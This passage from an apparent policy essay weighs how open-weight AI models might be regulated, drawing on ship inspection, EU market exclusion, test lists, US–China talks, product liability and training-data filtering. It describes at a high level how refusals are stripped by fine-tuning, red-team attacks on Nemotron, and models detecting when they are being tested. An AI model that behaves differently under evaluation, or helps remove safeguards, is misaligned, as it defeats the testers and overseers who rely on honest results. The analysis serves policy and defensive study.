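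Governments gain less directly from lax rules on open models than from lax rules on shipping. Liberia collects a fee for every ship on its register, while China collects nothing when Airbnb downloads a Qwen model. China may still value the influence that comes with wide use. Users are also easier to regulate than shipowners, because most businesses stay where their customers are. A bank in Germany can't escape German law by choosing a Chinese model. But the law only influences users who have something to lose, which leaves out most attackers.

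| Question | Ships | Incorporation | Data protection | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the jurisdiction? | The owner | Managers, usually with shareholders' approval | The company picks its EU base, but the GDPR follows its European users | Mostly the user, by downloading |
| Who bears the harm? | Crews, cargo owners and coasts | Mostly shareholders | Users, most of them outside the lead regulator's country | The user after a hijacking, strangers anywhere after misuse |
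| Can people see the quality? | Yes, through inspections and published lists | Partly, through share prices | Poorly, since a privacy policy is only a promise | Partly for the original, hardly at all for modified copies |
| Can a strict market exclude the product? | Yes, by detaining the ship | No, other states accept the company | Yes, for companies with business in Europe | Yes for products and hosted services, no for private copies |
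| Can a higher authority step in? | Only for members of bodies such as the EU | Yes, Congress | Yes, within the EU | Within the EU and the US, but not between the US and China |

Several entries in the last column contain two answers because a company that builds a model into a product depends on hosts, customers and courts, while a criminal with a private copy does not need them.

### Where someone could inspect a model

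Port inspections work because a ship has to enter a port to earn money. Businesses that use open models also depend on other companies. Cloud providers rent out computers and often offer ready-made copies of models. Hubs such as Hugging Face store model files, and app makers build models into products that public agencies and others buy. Any of these could refuse a model that no independent group has tested.

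Most companies that host open models currently want fewer barriers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face and GitHub all signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026), which urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". A host that turned away a popular model would also lose customers to its competitors. Hosts could agree to inspect models, as European ports agreed to inspect ships, but Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and a model hub in China, would have little reason to join a scheme designed by its American rivals.

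Public buyers have already acted, though not on the basis of safety tests. In July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order, which the government published in October, also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's models, as an effective inspection would have to. But it targets a company, so it excludes DeepSeek's safest model along with its least safe. Private hosts have made different choices. Microsoft had already made DeepSeek's R1 available to customers of its Azure cloud, according to Tao's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

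The best open models are so large that many criminals would have to rent machines to run them, and cloud providers could check who rents that much computing power. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, which would fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, and few criminals own such machines. However, a provider doesn't normally see which weights a customer loads, and smaller models can be just as dangerous. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which Tao describes as a smaller model, solved more of Moonshot's hacking tasks than the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro did.

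Inspectors would also need to know which model they were looking at. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that someone can download a model once, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. Cursor's users, for example, didn't know at first that Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model.

Inspection also works poorly without repeat visits, as it did for ships on their way to the scrapyard. A private copy of a model never has to return to a host, but the model's developer wants hosts to carry its next model. If the large hosts refused to carry one model, that could affect how carefully the developer tests the next one.

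### Could the EU keep an open model out?

California raised car standards in other places because carmakers wanted to sell cars in California. The European Commission has similar legal power over open models because it can fine developers and order them to withdraw a model. European cloud providers and app makers would then have to stop offering the model openly, and most businesses would probably comply. Private users could still download it from a foreign server. After Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in 2025, Italians could still download the weights of the company's models.

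Exclusion from a market also costs a developer less than it costs a carmaker. A carmaker shut out of California loses its sales there, but a developer that gives its weights away loses no sales when Europeans stop downloading them. It can still lose other business, such as paid access to its hosted models, so the threat is serious for Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, and weaker for a start-up with few European customers. Even a large developer may prefer to stay out for a while, as Meta did when it barred EU companies from using some Llama models.

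If a developer does comply, though, the effect could spread further than the GDPR's did. Amazon could give Europeans and Americans different privacy policies, but a developer can't keep a laxer version of its open weights from Europeans, who can download it wherever it is published. The developer would have to apply European standards to the whole release. Although open weights fit Bradford's condition about the value of the market badly, they therefore fit her condition that a product be hard to divide unusually well.

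### Could test reports work like the Paris lists?

The Paris lists put pressure on ship registries partly because inspectors judged every registry by the same published formula, and a bad record led to more inspections of its ships. Government reports on AI models have neither feature. CAISI has mostly compared Chinese open models with American closed ones, under different conditions, and no host or private buyer has to act on the results.

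A more useful list would cover every leading open model, run each one from its downloaded weights, and include attacks that first remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning. Testing software also costs much less than boarding ships, so testers could make many more attempts. Superagent.sh tried 63 new attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron, and about half succeeded. The margin of error for a sample that small is about 12 percentage points, but 5,000 independent attempts would reduce it to about 1.4. The harder problem is that models can often detect a test, as both groups that assessed DeepSeek noticed, and developers can train for tests they have seen. Testers would have to keep part of the test secret and replace it often.

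If such a list shows how easily attackers can hijack each model, companies have a selfish reason to consult it, as charterers do. But a list of how readily models help criminals would need consequences for poor ratings, such as a rule that public agencies avoid the worst-rated models.

Openness makes such lists easier to produce, because anyone can test published weights without the developer's permission. The industry letter says openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". It argues that many people can examine open models, find flaws and develop safeguards, as they have with open-source software, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

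The comparison with software works for flaws that hurt the user. When someone finds a security hole in an open-source program, its users install the fix because they are the ones at risk. Companies would do the same with a model that attackers can easily hijack. But a criminal won't give up a model that helps him for one that refuses, and Microsoft's letter acknowledges that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The letter also calls for protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms", but Özcan and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that people may discover a model is dangerous only after it has been released and misused.

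### What Trump and Xi agreed

No legislature can bind both the United States and China the way Congress can bind the US states, so the two countries would have to negotiate a common rule. Before a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump said that both countries opposed guardrails on AI and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). At the summit, the two countries nevertheless agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. It is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)).

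Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke. But he also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination against security risks and for keeping AI under human control.

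The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. None of these accounts mentions a rule on publishing weights.

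In a November commentary for the Chinese business publication Caixin, Abiri proposes that the talks next address what developers must do before releasing a system. Such an agreement would be easier to check for open models than for closed ones, because each government could download and test the other country's models. A government would find a breach too late to recall the weights, but it could still respond before the next release.

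Hacking is the most promising subject to start with, because each country fears it from the other. Bessent worries about attacks that use Chinese models, and Beijing worries that the US government might use Anthropic's Mythos. Attacks on third countries, such as the break-ins at South Korean banks, don't give either government the same motive. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, but the unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting is about tariffs.

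### Who could a victim sue over a modified copy?

Lawsuits could make developers more careful even without a common rule. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Its preamble (reproduced by Lexaris) says the law should treat AI system providers as manufacturers.

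The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Software can still be supplied commercially when it is free of charge. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service could therefore be liable, but a university that publishes them for research probably would not be.

Suppose an anonymous hobbyist uploads a copy of a model with its refusals removed, and a criminal uses it to hurt someone. A business that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, but the hobbyist is not a business and probably couldn't pay damages anyway. The original developer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. The victim could reply that the model was already defective when released, because the developer knew how easily people remove refusals. Courts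 would have to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect from a published model.

The law is also unclear about how much someone has to change a model before they take on the developer's responsibilities. Under the EU's AI Act, the usual threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). For DeepSeek V3 that would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than it takes to remove refusals. Under the liability directive, where product-safety rules set no threshold, responsibility depends on whether the change made the product more dangerous and whether the manufacturer failed to foresee it in its risk assessment. Removing refusals does make a model more dangerous, but any careful developer would foresee it. Whoever removes the refusals might therefore not be responsible for the model under either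 law.

Even a successful claim would cover only part of the harm. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost private data, so a bank could not use it after a break-in. Victims would also have to link their loss to a particular model, and attackers rarely reveal which one they used.

When the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also sue the importer. In some cases a distributor becomes liable if it cannot name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month. If courts treated hosts and hubs as distributors, those companies would have a strong reason to find out where each model came from.

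In the United States, most victims suing a developer would have to show that it was negligent. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare, so good practice could gradually become close to a legal duty. If most large developers tested how dangerous their models become after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, a developer that skipped the test would be easier to sue. But a developer with weak safeguards could also defend itself by pointing out that its competitors do no better. Victims would also find it hard to collect damages from a foreign developer with no assets in the country, so lawsuits may burden domestic developers more than their foreign rivals.

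Legal scholars disagree about whether openness should count in a developer's favour. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects an exemption for open-source AI, comparing it to the discredited doctrine that charities could not be sued for harm they caused. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open systems to encourage their development, while accepting that openness may increase misuse. Their disagreement matters less for companies such as Tencent and OpenAI, which release models for commercial reasons.

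dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post, would instead divide responsibility according to what each party controls. Developers would answer for training and release, product builders for the permissions they give a model, and users for deliberate misuse. This is sensible when all three can pay, but the person who deliberately misuses a model often can't, or never gets caught. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* adds that the people who modify models are too numerous and varied to regulate easily. One alternative it considers is to make the original developer reduce the risk from modifications. For published weights, this would mean safeguards that are hard to remove.

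### Safeguards that are harder to strip out

Removable safeguards weaken all of these forces, because the copy that a host, tester or court examines may not be the one that does the damage. When a port makes an owner repair a ship, the ship leaves safer, but when a host requires a model to refuse dangerous requests, an attacker can still download the approved model and easily remove its refusals. Resistance to hijacking is more likely to remain, since honest users want to keep it.

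Filtering the training data produces a more durable safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they removed every document containing suspicious terms, and in another a small classifier reviewed some of those documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, while attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

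That further training used up to 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the models' original training. A well-funded group with enough specialist text might therefore get further. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined further training with access to the missing information.

Suppressing dangerous knowledge during training may work better than filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They filtered out medical text and also inserted training steps that made the model worse at predicting it. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Their model had one billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2,800 times as many, so the result may not hold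 at that size. However, larger models lost less other knowledge relative to the protection they gained.

Developers of specialised biological models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes two examples, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left out data on certain viruses. It also cites evidence that further training on the omitted data can improve some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities.

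Legitimate researchers and defenders may need knowledge that data filtering removes from a model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models give the public a filtered version and trusted users a complete one, since a developer can add the removed material back fairly efficiently. An open developer could adapt this by publishing the filtered model's weights and keeping the complete model on its own servers, where it could sell access. Moonshot has already trained Kimi K3.1 Pro both with and without its security data.

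*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same filtering methods can serve censors. A developer can use a simple list of keywords to remove a historical event from training data, and others who reuse that data may pass on the gap without knowing it. To avoid this, a government or host that required filtering would need to define the forbidden subjects narrowly and publicly.

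Hosts and governments that want developers to filter training data would do better to announce the standard before training starts. A detained ship loses a couple of days on average, but a developer that failed an inspection because of its training data might have to repeat months of work, and hosts and governments would probably be reluctant to demand that. They don't yet have a good standard for hacking, because when Moonshot removed security data, its model lost only a small part of its new ability.

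### Will the market split?

The most likely result is a split market, as in shipping. Banks, public agencies and their suppliers depend on hosts, insurers and courts, and they may increasingly choose models with published tests. Tencent's system card and DeepSeek's outside assessment suggest that some Chinese developers want to be able to serve such customers. Other users would keep choosing whatever was cheap and capable, and some would choose copies altered to remove the safeguards.

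At sea, the split at least separates many of the good ships from the bad ones, but with open models, a careful bank and a criminal can start from the same file. Wider use of well-tested models would therefore do little to prevent misuse. It would help more against hijacking, because each company that switches to a more resistant model protects itself.

Beijing could change this outcome by stopping the release of the weights of leading Chinese models. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. American open models are about three months behind, so a halt to Chinese releases would delay attackers' access to new capabilities only briefly unless Washington also restricted American releases.
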